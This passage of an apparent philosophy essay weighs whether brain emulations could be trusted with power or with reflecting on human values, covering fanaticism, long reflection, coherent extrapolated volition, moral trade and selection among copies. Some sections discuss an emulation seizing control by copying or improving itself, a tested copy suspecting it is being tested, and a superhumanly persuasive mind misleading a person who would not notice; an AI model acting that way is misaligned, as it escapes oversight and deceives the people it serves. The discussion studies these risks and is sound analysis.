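The people who most want power may be the worst people to give it to. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and they seem fairly stable over a lifetime. People who score high on them may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because these traits go with a strong desire for power. Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking such leaders to long-term harm is fairly weak. Historians may also be quicker to see cruelty in rulers whose policies killed many people.

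Psychiatrists have probably not diagnosed the most dangerous psychopaths. A psychopath who acts on impulse often ends up in prison, where researchers can study him. One with good self-control has no reason to seek treatment, benefits from seeming kind, and can lie on a questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann therefore want measures of character that people can't easily manipulate, and suggest asking a candidate's former colleagues and associates.

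Those measures might miss fanatics, many of whom are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. It counts fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It also reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever. The same respondents also chose "forever" when asked separately how long unbearable pain should last, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers.

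Agreeing with a survey statement is easier than acting on it, and many of these respondents might recoil from doing so. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that an ordinary person would use unlimited power mercifully. Reflection might not help, since a fanatic may regard doubt as a sin and still endorse his values after thinking about them under good conditions. An emulation of him could then keep its values through reflection and still be a catastrophe for everyone he hated. Some fanatics change their minds, and strong convictions don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical views for his time, but he rejected violence and remained open to evidence.

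### What power does to people

A decent candidate might also become worse after gaining power. Dearnaley points out that very few autocrats have served their people well, though he adds that autocrats may be a biased sample. It is hard to tell from history how much of their conduct came from having power and how much from the character of people who pursue it. Choosing an emulation by lottery would avoid favoring people who pursue power, but power could still change the one chosen. Some rulers who rose within autocratic systems still did relatively well by their people, and Althaus and Baumann name Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev among them.

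Experiments can separate the two causes by giving people power at random. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2015 paper by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, who had participants act as leaders and divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves at a cost to the whole group. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice did this more. In a second experiment, with 240 people, leaders who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

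Other laboratory findings about power have not replicated well. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who recalled having power over someone became worse at seeing another person's point of view. When the Many Labs 3 project repeated one of those experiments with students from 20 participant pools, it found essentially no effect. In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues reported that holding an expansive posture for two minutes made people take more risks and raised their testosterone. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people instead of 42. Their participants felt more powerful, but their behaviour and hormones didn't change.

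Recalling a memory or holding a posture is a weak substitute for having power, so these failures don't settle whether power itself corrupts. The leaders in Bendahan's study controlled real money, which makes it more relevant, but the sums were small and their control was brief. Nobody can run an experiment on unlimited power. One reader of Carlsmith's essay said he wouldn't trust even his present self with it, and that he knew no way to reflect well except among many people of roughly equal power.

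### Choosing one person or emulating many

Careful selection would remove some of the danger. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them and wrongly rejects a tenth of the others. Of the 892 who pass, one is dangerous. But dangerous people would be especially keen to apply, and good at faking. If 100 of every 1,000 applicants are dangerous, and the test catches only half of them and still wrongly rejects a tenth of the others, then 50 of the 860 who pass are dangerous, or about one in 17. These invented figures show why it might be safer to approach people who haven't applied.

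Researchers could also test the emulation itself by putting copies of it in staged situations, as Shulman proposed, and offering one of them what looked like total power. But the copy might suspect a test, and researchers could never stage the thousand years that would follow. A reader of Dearnaley's post suggested going further by editing and monitoring an emulation in a laboratory until it was better aligned than an ordinary person. He admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a human-like mind, and he would accept it only to save humanity. Another participant in the debate over Carlsmith's essay thought that some people could probably be trusted with absolute power, but that nobody could identify them in advance.

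Wyeth's answer is to avoid relying on one person. When a reader of his 2025 post raised the danger of emulating sociopaths and religious zealots, he replied that he wanted to emulate more than ten people, at least once the technology had been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. He argued that if some turned out to be evil, the rest could band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

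Whether using more emulations makes the plan safer depends on how easily one could overpower the others. Suppose there are 11 emulations and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being ruthless. If seizing control takes a majority, the chance that enough of them are ruthless is about 0.03 percent. If any one of them could do it alone, by copying itself or improving its mind faster than the others, the chance that at least one is ruthless is about 69 percent, and adding more emulations raises it. For the plan to work, operators would have to keep the emulations roughly equal in speed, number of copies and intelligence.

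The emulations' characters are also unlikely to be independent, because the same organisation would choose them all, probably from people it knew and admired. Wyeth's second batch would probably include many "rationalists", members of the intellectual community that he and most of his readers belong to. People from one community may share a blind spot, and a majority vote would then confirm it.

Wei Dai told Wyeth that he feared people doing terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Wyeth shared the fear but thought that good government among the emulations could prevent it. He said surveillance might be easier in a society that runs on computers, though the possible suffering would be much greater. He admitted that the human record is poor, since countries with laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms. A group of emulations might likewise keep one another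 in check and still agree to mistreat those who had no power among them.

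## A society of emulations: argument, status and competition

Emulations in a group could argue about ethics as well as stop one another from seizing power, and each might notice mistakes that the others had missed. If a hundred of them examine an argument with a hidden flaw, and each has a 5 percent chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 percent. In an early debate about uploading, one participant hoped that a large and diverse culture of emulations would correct any member who went astray.

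The calculation assumes that the hundred members have no shared blind spot. It also leaves out the need for the member who spots the flaw to persuade the other ninety-nine, who may have reasons for not listening that are unrelated to the argument.

### The long reflection

The best-known plan for a whole society to think before it acts comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and it doesn't depend on emulation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then spend a long time working out what they really want, and then set about achieving it. Until they are confident of the broad direction, they avoid steps that might permanently settle much of the future, such as genetically redesigning human beings. MacAskill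 describes a society that reflects and keeps its options open as much as it can. *The Precipice* suggests centuries or more for this reflection, while MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Long reflection*.

The argument for waiting is that a delay would lose much less than a permanent mistake. If civilisation could last a billion years, waiting ten thousand years would use only a hundred-thousandth of that time, so it would be worthwhile even if it made a good outcome only slightly more likely.

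Robin Hanson attacked the plan in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around cars, for example, but undoing that now would take generations. To prevent all such change for centuries, a world government would have to intrude on people's lives far more than one that only prevented nuclear wars and pandemics. People would also grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

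In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker asks whether anyone could eliminate the risk of catastrophe without first making the kind of major decision that the long reflection is meant to postpone. He also wonders why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would want to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and therefore their capacity for moral progress.

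Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could complete ten thousand years of reflection in ten calendar years, so the rest of the world would have to postpone its irreversible decisions for only a decade. Stefan Torges, writing in Forethought's newsletter, holds that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". Running whole people faster might speed up both. But the emulations would still live through all ten thousand years. They could develop the habits that Hanson expects of a static society, and might end the decade convinced that reflection should never stop.

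### Coherent extrapolated volition

In coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI predicts what people would conclude, so the world doesn't have to stop changing while they think. To explain "volition", Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred decides on box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His volition is therefore for box B, because he would choose it if he knew. Extrapolation extends this from a single fact to everything Fred might want if he were wiser and better informed.

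The definition also includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", influencing one another as they learned. A society of emulations could go through this process instead of relying on a prediction of it. The LessWrong page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the AI as repeating its prediction for humanity as a whole and finding the desires that converge.

A wish is coherent in Yudkowsky's sense only if many extrapolated people clearly and strongly support it and it meets no strong opposition. He wanted it to be easier to block an action than to approve one. If 70 percent of extrapolated people mildly wanted to abolish sleep and 30 percent hated the idea, a majority vote would abolish sleep, but the AI would leave it alone because the wish isn't coherent. A wish to cure a disease that kills children would probably pass. The scheme therefore gives useful guidance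 only if people agree about a lot.

Critics doubted that people's extrapolated values would converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) will eventually die out. Another post, *CEV*, argues that coherence becomes harder the more the AI extrapolates, because people disagree more about distant ideals, such as the sort of person they wish to be, than about practical, nearby matters. The post therefore proposes finding out what humanity jointly wants first and extrapolating only afterwards. This would preserve agreement at the start, but it would also build people's shared mistakes into the starting point. In 1700, that starting point would have included much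 that most people now reject.

### Whether reflective people would agree

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take up this question in *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay mentioned earlier. There are some reasons for optimism. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, as one might expect given their common fears and attachments. Many of their disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could bring them to agree. Some disputes rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has also moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women.

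MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less reassuring than it looks. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on their value and still ultimately want different things. Past moral progress may also have had causes that don't apply to every group. People who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do that, and someone could design digital minds that never complain about servitude.

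People also have no agreed method of reflection. Each person has to decide how much weight to give her intuitions against a simple theory, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far she is willing to move from her present views. MacAskill and Moorhouse call open choices like these "free parameters". A shared moral theory would not settle all of them. Shulman's classical utilitarians, who disagree about perfect pleasure, would also have to agree on which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently.

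Moral facts, if they exist, could lead people to the same answers. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that most people would find the truth weird, and that many would avoid learning it or would learn it and not change what they do. Someone may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection she would give her money to strangers, and still spend it on a birthday present for her partner. If there are no moral facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people should make every open choice in the same way.

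They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. In a small model of how discussion would change this, a person's view on some question is a position on a line, and she takes one step left or right at random each year. In a society of 100 such people, discussion also moves each member 1 percent of the way towards the average every year. The table gives typical (root mean square) distances in steps.

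| Years | Gap between two people who think separately | Gap between two members of the society | Distance of the society's average from its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 10 | 100 |

Discussion keeps the members within about ten steps of one another however long they continue, but nothing stops their average position from drifting. A lone thinker would be about 1,000 steps from her start after a million years. An advantage of reflecting together is that the society's average would drift much less, because the members' random steps partly cancel out, as long as no fashion moves everyone the same way. But an outsider who found a hundred thoughtful emulations in near agreement couldn't conclude that they had discovered anything, because a second society that started from the same place might agree just as closely on a position about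 140 steps away.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree may still each get most of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a bargain between a large group with ordinary ideas of a good life and a small group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible to exist. The first group takes the Milky Way, the second takes the other galaxies within reach, and each gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Sometimes the parties needn't divide anything. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could together create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

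Such bargains are harder between people whose views look similar. If Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both. Each could make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

People who share a moral concern can also gain by funding it together, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) explains. Suppose each of 1,000 emulations has one unit of resources, and values a unit spent on herself at 1 and a unit anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.01. Acting alone, each spends her unit on herself and gets 1. If they all contribute to ending factory farming, each gets 1,000 × 0.01, or 10, without becoming less selfish. But they need a binding agreement, because a member who kept her unit while the other 999 contributed would get 10.99.

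Threats are the most serious danger in a world of bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his standards than if he had never met her. In a society that runs on computers, Alice could threaten to mistreat copies of people instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if suffering counts for more than happiness, a small share of resources used to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value.

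Trade also needs the right starting conditions. If one person or a few people hold all the power, the best moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Despite these problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what it could. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10 percent.

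A bargain between emulations would have to hold even after their values changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent systems might make contracts impossible to break, but an emulation whose values had drifted for five thousand years would then have to keep her side of the bargain in return for something she no longer wanted.

### Status and sincere extremes

Wei Dai doubts that most people think about ethics the way these schemes require. In 2021 he complained that many alignment researchers imagine people who suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to reason their way out. He thinks this describes moral philosophers and few others. For a more typical picture, he cited *The Status Game* by Will Storr, who argues that people earn standing in their groups by displaying virtue, and that they experience their group's rules as facts. One of Storr's examples is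 the writer Arthur Koestler, who joined the Communist Party in 1931 and sincerely felt that the whole universe had fallen into place.

A contest for esteem can push a society to an extreme that no member intended. Suppose members give 5 percent of their time to a cause that everyone admires, and each tries to give slightly more than the average. If this raises the average by 2 percent of its current level each round, they will be giving 36 percent of their time after 100 rounds and all of it after about 151, leaving no time for anything else even if the cause is good. If the cause is mistaken, a member who notices will have trouble persuading the others, because she will seem to want to give less.

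Outside pressure can also change sincere beliefs. The Forethought essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

There is much less evidence that status explains most of morality than the examples suggest. Storr cites a study in which only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous, but a woman who gives her brother a kidney can hardly do so anonymously, whatever her motives. One critic complained that writers on these forums seldom define status and use it to explain everything. Another alignment researcher told Dai that status mainly affects the values people profess, while their real values are largely genetic and hard to change. If so, a society might come to profess extreme values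 that its members are reluctant to live by. But communist and religious movements suggest that people sometimes do live by such values, at least for a while.

The same researcher pointed out that moral philosophers also compete for status, but in a group that awards it for different things. Dai agreed, and worried about what would happen to that group once everyone used AI advisers to compete. A comment in *Wei Dai's Shortform* similarly describes most people as playing status games that aren't about careful philosophy. This suggests that it would partly help to choose members who admire people for finding mistakes, as scientists at their best do. But such a group would reward clever objections, including some that are wrong.

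The researcher also proposed letting an AI build a private utopia for each person, with as much contact with others as that person wanted. Dai replied that people who live for status need somebody to outrank, and might fill their private worlds with simulated inferiors, or simulated enemies to punish. The researcher would have banned copying existing people without their consent, but conceded that people could still invent inferiors. Dai said that part of him was more afraid of many futures in which people solve alignment than of one in which a paperclipper wipes out all life.

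### Selection among copies

In a society of emulations, people could copy those they admired, making admired people more numerous. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which employers instead copy the emulations, or "ems", who do the most work for the least pay. Anyone can add a worker for the price of the hardware, and as the supply of such workers grows, wages fall towards the cost of running them. Employers don't make more copies of ems who want long holidays, even though nobody punishes those ems.

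Scott Alexander granted that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone happily works eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who feel that way. He still wanted to defend his own values against it, however provincial they were. Hanson has said that the world of his book contains much that he values, probably more than today's world does.

Even a slight advantage in copying can transform a population. Suppose that 1 percent of emulations care only about work, and that they multiply 1 percent faster per round than everyone else. The ratio of work-lovers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each round. Work-lovers become a majority once 1.01<sup>*n*</sup> exceeds 99, at round *n* = 462.

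| Rounds | Share of work-lovers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 6.9% |
| 300 | 16.7% |
| 400 | 35.1% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 924 | 99% |

No individual changes her mind. If interviewed at the beginning and again at the end, each survivor would give the same answers, and her copies would give them too. But the society's values would have changed almost completely. With one round a month, the work-lovers would become the majority in under 39 years.

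Persuasion could stop the work-lovers' relative growth if it won over about 1 percent of them each round, since 1.01 × 0.99 is just under 1. But it would have to keep working for as long as their advantage lasted, and work-lovers who were hard to persuade would leave more copies than the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse list evolutionary forces among the things that could stop humanity from choosing its future, even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to study how ethical systems could stay viable against more ruthless ones.

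### Competing now and living later

Selection need not favour people who love work for its own sake. An emulation who cares about poetry but sees that poets leave few copies can work as hard as anyone for a thousand rounds, save what she earns, and spend it on poetry when the competition is over. If every type is patient enough to do this, competition will reward skill and self-control without favouring any particular final values. It might even favour generous people. The Forethought essay points out that those who save will come to own more than those who spend, and that altruists have an extra reason to save because they care about future people. But patient misers and fanatics would also do well.

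The plan works only if the poet still loves poetry at the end. To ensure that, she has to check each new copy and each improvement to her own mind, and reject some that would have made her more productive. A rival who doesn't mind what her successors value can skip the checks. If checking reduces the careful emulations' growth by 1 percent each round, the earlier table applies again, with the careless in place of the work-lovers. The careless emulations would end up with most of the resources, even though they would not keep any particular set of values.

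The poet may also change without any edit. Over a thousand rounds of paid work, she could grow fond of the work itself, as the shopper grew fond of her drive to the supermarket.

A society could try to remove the pressure. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses world government, strong global coordination and defensive advantage as ways to prevent a future determined by evolution. If defence is much easier than attack, a group that grows slowly can at least keep what it has. For emulations, the simplest rule would be to limit the number of copies of any one person. That would stop the work-lovers from outnumbering everyone else, although they could still grow richer. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to check every large computer for as long as the reflection lasted, and Hanson's objection to a world government would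 apply to them too.

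## The emulation that comes back: judging values from limited knowledge

Suppose that Ruth, who is 45 and has a small daughter, lets researchers scan her brain and run the emulation at a million times human speed. The emulation comes back a year later, after thinking about ethics for a million subjective years, and recommends that hospitals assign newborns to parents by lottery, because a child's prospects shouldn't depend on who gave birth to her. Ruth finds the idea repugnant. A powerful AI will carry out the plan everywhere if she approves it, so she has to decide whether to defer to the emulation.

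Ruth has an obvious reason to defer to the emulation. It started with all her knowledge and affections and has had far longer to think, and she agreed to the project because she thought her own opinions might be mistaken. People defer to doctors for similar reasons, but they can check how many of a doctor's patients recover. Ruth has no such record for moral advice, so she may be unable to tell whether the emulation has discovered something about fairness or forgotten what it is like to love a child.

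### What an idealised self would value

A popular view in metaethics implies that Ruth's emulation is right about her values if it reflected in the right way. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith calls this view idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if she would have certain attitudes towards it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after going through some idealising procedure, and that it is valuable *because* she would have those attitudes. Without "because", the definition would also fit the view that there are independent moral facts which an idealised person would detect.

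The view explains how people can be wrong about what they want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who sadistically wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't want this. Learning who the man is corrects the first mistake, but Harriet already has the facts, so an idealising procedure has to side with one of her desires against the other. Ruth's emulation has presumably made such choices many times in a million years.

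Ruth can't check the results against a record of her own values, because a brain doesn't contain one. Idealising subjectivists think her real values are whatever the right procedure produces from her beliefs, habits and feelings.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, which it describes as a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. To Carlsmith, a world of happy puppies seems a safer choice. The galaxy-sized version tells him that would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or its values have gone wrong.

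### Choosing a procedure

One possible standard for the right procedure is full information. Ruth's emulation may know everything about how children fare with and without their birth parents. But the facts don't determine how to weigh a mother's attachment against a stranger's prospects, and the order in which the emulation learned those facts may have affected its answer. Carlsmith also questions whether a fully informed mind has any authority over the creature it came from. Someone could start with an ant and add knowledge until it became a kind of god, but it would be strange to ask the god what the ant should want.

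Ruth could instead rely on her own opinions about how to reflect. She may think people should decide such things calmly, after hearing from everyone affected, but also trust what she feels when she holds her daughter. Those opinions can conflict, just as her other opinions do. If she treats one method as final, she can never discover that it was a bad one. In practice, a person would start to doubt her favourite method if it led her to conclude that she should give up her child.

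Ruth might then ask which method she would choose if she were wiser. This is circular, because "wiser" has to mean idealised by some method. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select. The emulation will probably approve of the process that formed it, but so would an emulation brainwashed into loving paperclips. More supervision doesn't solve the problem either. Even if ten copies had spent a thousand years checking every step, she could still ask why there weren't a hundred, and who had checked the work of the ten.

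The view can also make people too passive. Suppose the emulation has all the facts and asks what it should do. On one simple version of the view, it should do whatever it would do if it had all the facts. But it already has them, and what it would do is try to do what it should, so the answer is circular. To get out of the circle, it has to decide something without deferring to another version of itself. Carlsmith thinks that people have to make such choices throughout reflection, and that by making them they partly create their values instead of discovering them.

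### Advisers without authority

Carlsmith therefore treats idealised selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much more intelligent than he is. He trusts this ghost a good deal. He then imagines letting it copy itself, invite other people in, experiment on its own mind under supervision and build a civilisation. He would want to hear the civilisation's conclusions, but he would trust its values less and less as he stopped being able to understand them.

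A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under some conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. On this account, Ruth has no duty to adopt her emulation's values, even if every idealised version of her would share them.

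Some choices are still better than others. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake for him. If most of Ruth's plausible later selves opposed the lottery, she would have a similar reason to dismiss it. Carlsmith is less clear about what should guide a choice when those selves disagree, and admits he has no worked-out account of how it could avoid being arbitrary. His approach also suits private decisions better than it suits Ruth's, because although she can create her own values, other parents would lose their babies as a result.

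### Whether one mind can compare different lives

Philosophers argued about similar problems in the 1990s, in a debate about well-being. According to full-information theories, something benefits a person if she would choose it for herself once she fully understood the lives open to her. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton developed or endorsed such theories. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the approach was unworkable.

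A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 explains Sobel's objections. One is that a person can judge some lives only by living them, but living one life may leave her unable to experience another without bias. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), which looks back at his 1994 paper, gives the example of first kisses. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like for her.

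An ideal judge might live many lives in turn, forgetting each before the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubted that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook would let the judge evaluate it properly, and thought the process might drive the judge insane. The judge's opinions would also keep changing, so its advice would depend on when someone asked. After experiencing something close to perfection, it might think an ordinary person was better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives too harshly after severe brain damage.

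Ruth's emulation could have all these problems. It may remember every hour she spent with her daughter, but it has had a million years of other experiences since. If those include thousands of deep friendships, losing one family may seem a small loss. A copy woken from the day of the scan would feel as Ruth does, but it couldn't compare family life with anything the emulation has learned. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that people can value things as they do partly because of the limitations that a full-information theory removes. A mother's love, for example, may depend partly on having few children and little time.

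Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examined the idea of a "birds-eye point of view" that would take in every life a person might lead. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) describes two arguments against it. First, an adviser who fully understands a person's options may need feelings that the person lacks, and the person may not care what such an adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would. Second, some choices are about what sort of person to be. To appreciate both a life of close attention to other people and a life of obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

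Norlin doubted that Rosati had proved such an adviser impossible, and pointed out that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could instead be based on what the person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. For Ruth, this standard would favour advice from a self who had thought for ten or twenty years over advice from one who had thought for a million.

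### Enoch's watch

David Enoch asked a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If a person's desires create value, why prefer idealised desires to the ones she has? As Sobel explains the argument, Enoch compared idealising a person to maintaining a watch. People maintain a watch because they want it to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, no reading could be wrong, and nobody would have this reason to maintain it. Enoch concluded that only people who think there are independent facts about value for desires to track can give the natural reason for idealising them.

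Sobel replied that idealising has a different purpose, which is to make sure that a person is responding to the thing itself. Someone tasting ice cream carefully might rinse her mouth between flavours and change their order, so that the taste of toothpaste, for example, doesn't affect her response. This doesn't assume that one flavour is the right one to like. Similarly, someone who wants a thing because she has a false picture of it doesn't, in a sense, want that thing at all. Information gives her what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of what getting it would be like. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

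Sobel's reply is convincing for cases like the ice cream, but it justifies only part of what happened to Ruth's emulation. It gives her a reason to learn what a world with a birth lottery would be like, since she may have a false picture of it, but not to adopt the desires of a mind whose tastes have changed. Similarly, a better way to taste ice cream wouldn't include changing the taster's tongue. Sobel was also writing only about what is good for the person who has the desires, while the lottery would affect everyone else's children.

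### Scepticism and moral truth

A sceptic might conclude that no way of reflecting is better than another except by standards somebody happens to hold. One reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly argued that different councils of ghosts would give different advice, as would different ways of consulting them, and that nobody has a neutral way to choose the right council. If so, the emulation may have no more authority after a million years of reflection than it had on the first day.

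But this scepticism also applies to Ruth's present values. Her feelings about her daughter come partly from how evolution shaped parents and where she grew up, and she didn't choose either. If a value is arbitrary because a different path would have produced a different one, then her disgust at the lottery is arbitrary too. So although scepticism removes a reason to defer to the emulation, it doesn't give her a reason to trust herself more.

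A moral realist would say that the lottery is either right or wrong, whatever Ruth or her emulation thinks. A million years of ethics might then be like a million years of mathematics, and Ruth's disgust might be no better as evidence than an untrained person's feeling that a theorem must be false. In the discussion of the essay, one reader suggested treating idealising subjectivism as a stopgap until people understand the nature of morality. Someone deeply confused about mathematics might likewise say that a mathematical claim is true if an idealised version of her would believe it, which would be a reasonable guide to mathematical truth but a poor account of what it is.

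Carlsmith replied that he had once thought along those lines. He had reasoned that if careful reflection tracks moral facts, people should reflect. If there are moral facts that reflection doesn't track, reflecting is still the best anyone can do, and if idealising subjectivism is true, reflection gives the right answer by definition. He lost confidence in this argument when he came to doubt that "reflecting" names one definite procedure. He also said that realists have almost no explanation of why people's moral beliefs should match facts that exist outside the natural world. The reader considered this weak evidence against realism, because there may be an explanation that humans aren't clever enough to find.

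Even if the realist is right, Ruth doesn't know whether her emulation found the truth or made a mistake in its first century of reflection and built on it. Whichever view she holds, she has to find out how the emulation reached its conclusion.

### Being convinced

The simplest test is to ask the emulation to explain itself and see whether Ruth comes to agree. But a skilled speaker can convince people of false things as well as true ones. A million years would give the emulation plenty of practice at persuasion, and it knows her mind from the inside.

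AI systems already persuade people better than experts do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after an online conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it. The conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

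The AI systems seem to have won mainly by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers restricted an AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

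These were ordinary political questions, and the listeners had agreed to take part in a survey. Few of them probably felt as strongly about the questions as Ruth does about her daughter, so an AI of this kind might not change her mind much. But nobody has measured how persuasive a mind with a million years of experience could be, and if it misled her, she would probably not notice.

Ruth could slow the emulation down and limit it to short messages. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of its proposals are sound, and that without these limits it convinces her of 80 percent of the sound ones and 60 percent of the unsound ones. A proposal that convinces her then has a 57 percent chance of being sound, up from 50 percent. If the limits cut those rates to 50 and 10 percent, the chance would be 83 percent. This improvement depends on the limits weakening false arguments more than true ones.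 Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a restricted AI persuades less, but they did not show that difference.

She could also wait. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Ruth still favoured the lottery a year after her last conversation with the emulation, its eloquence probably wouldn't be the reason. But people forget good reasons too, so a return to her old opinion wouldn't show that she had been right the first time.

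Carlsmith, crediting a discussion with Shulman, suggests that a method of persuasion is less trustworthy if it would have worked for any message. For a more direct check, researchers could start several fresh copies of Ruth from the original scan and have the emulation argue for the lottery to half of them and against it to the other half. If it convinced both halves, Ruth could learn almost nothing about the lottery from the fact that the emulation can convince her.

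If it convinced only the first half, the result would be more encouraging, but some ideas may capture people because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can predict that reading it would make her an egoist and that she would be glad of the change, but she still doesn't know whether the book would enlighten or corrupt her. Some changes that people trust also fail the test. For example, Ruth would have loved almost any town she had grown up in, and few people would call that brainwashing.

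### Small steps and earlier selves

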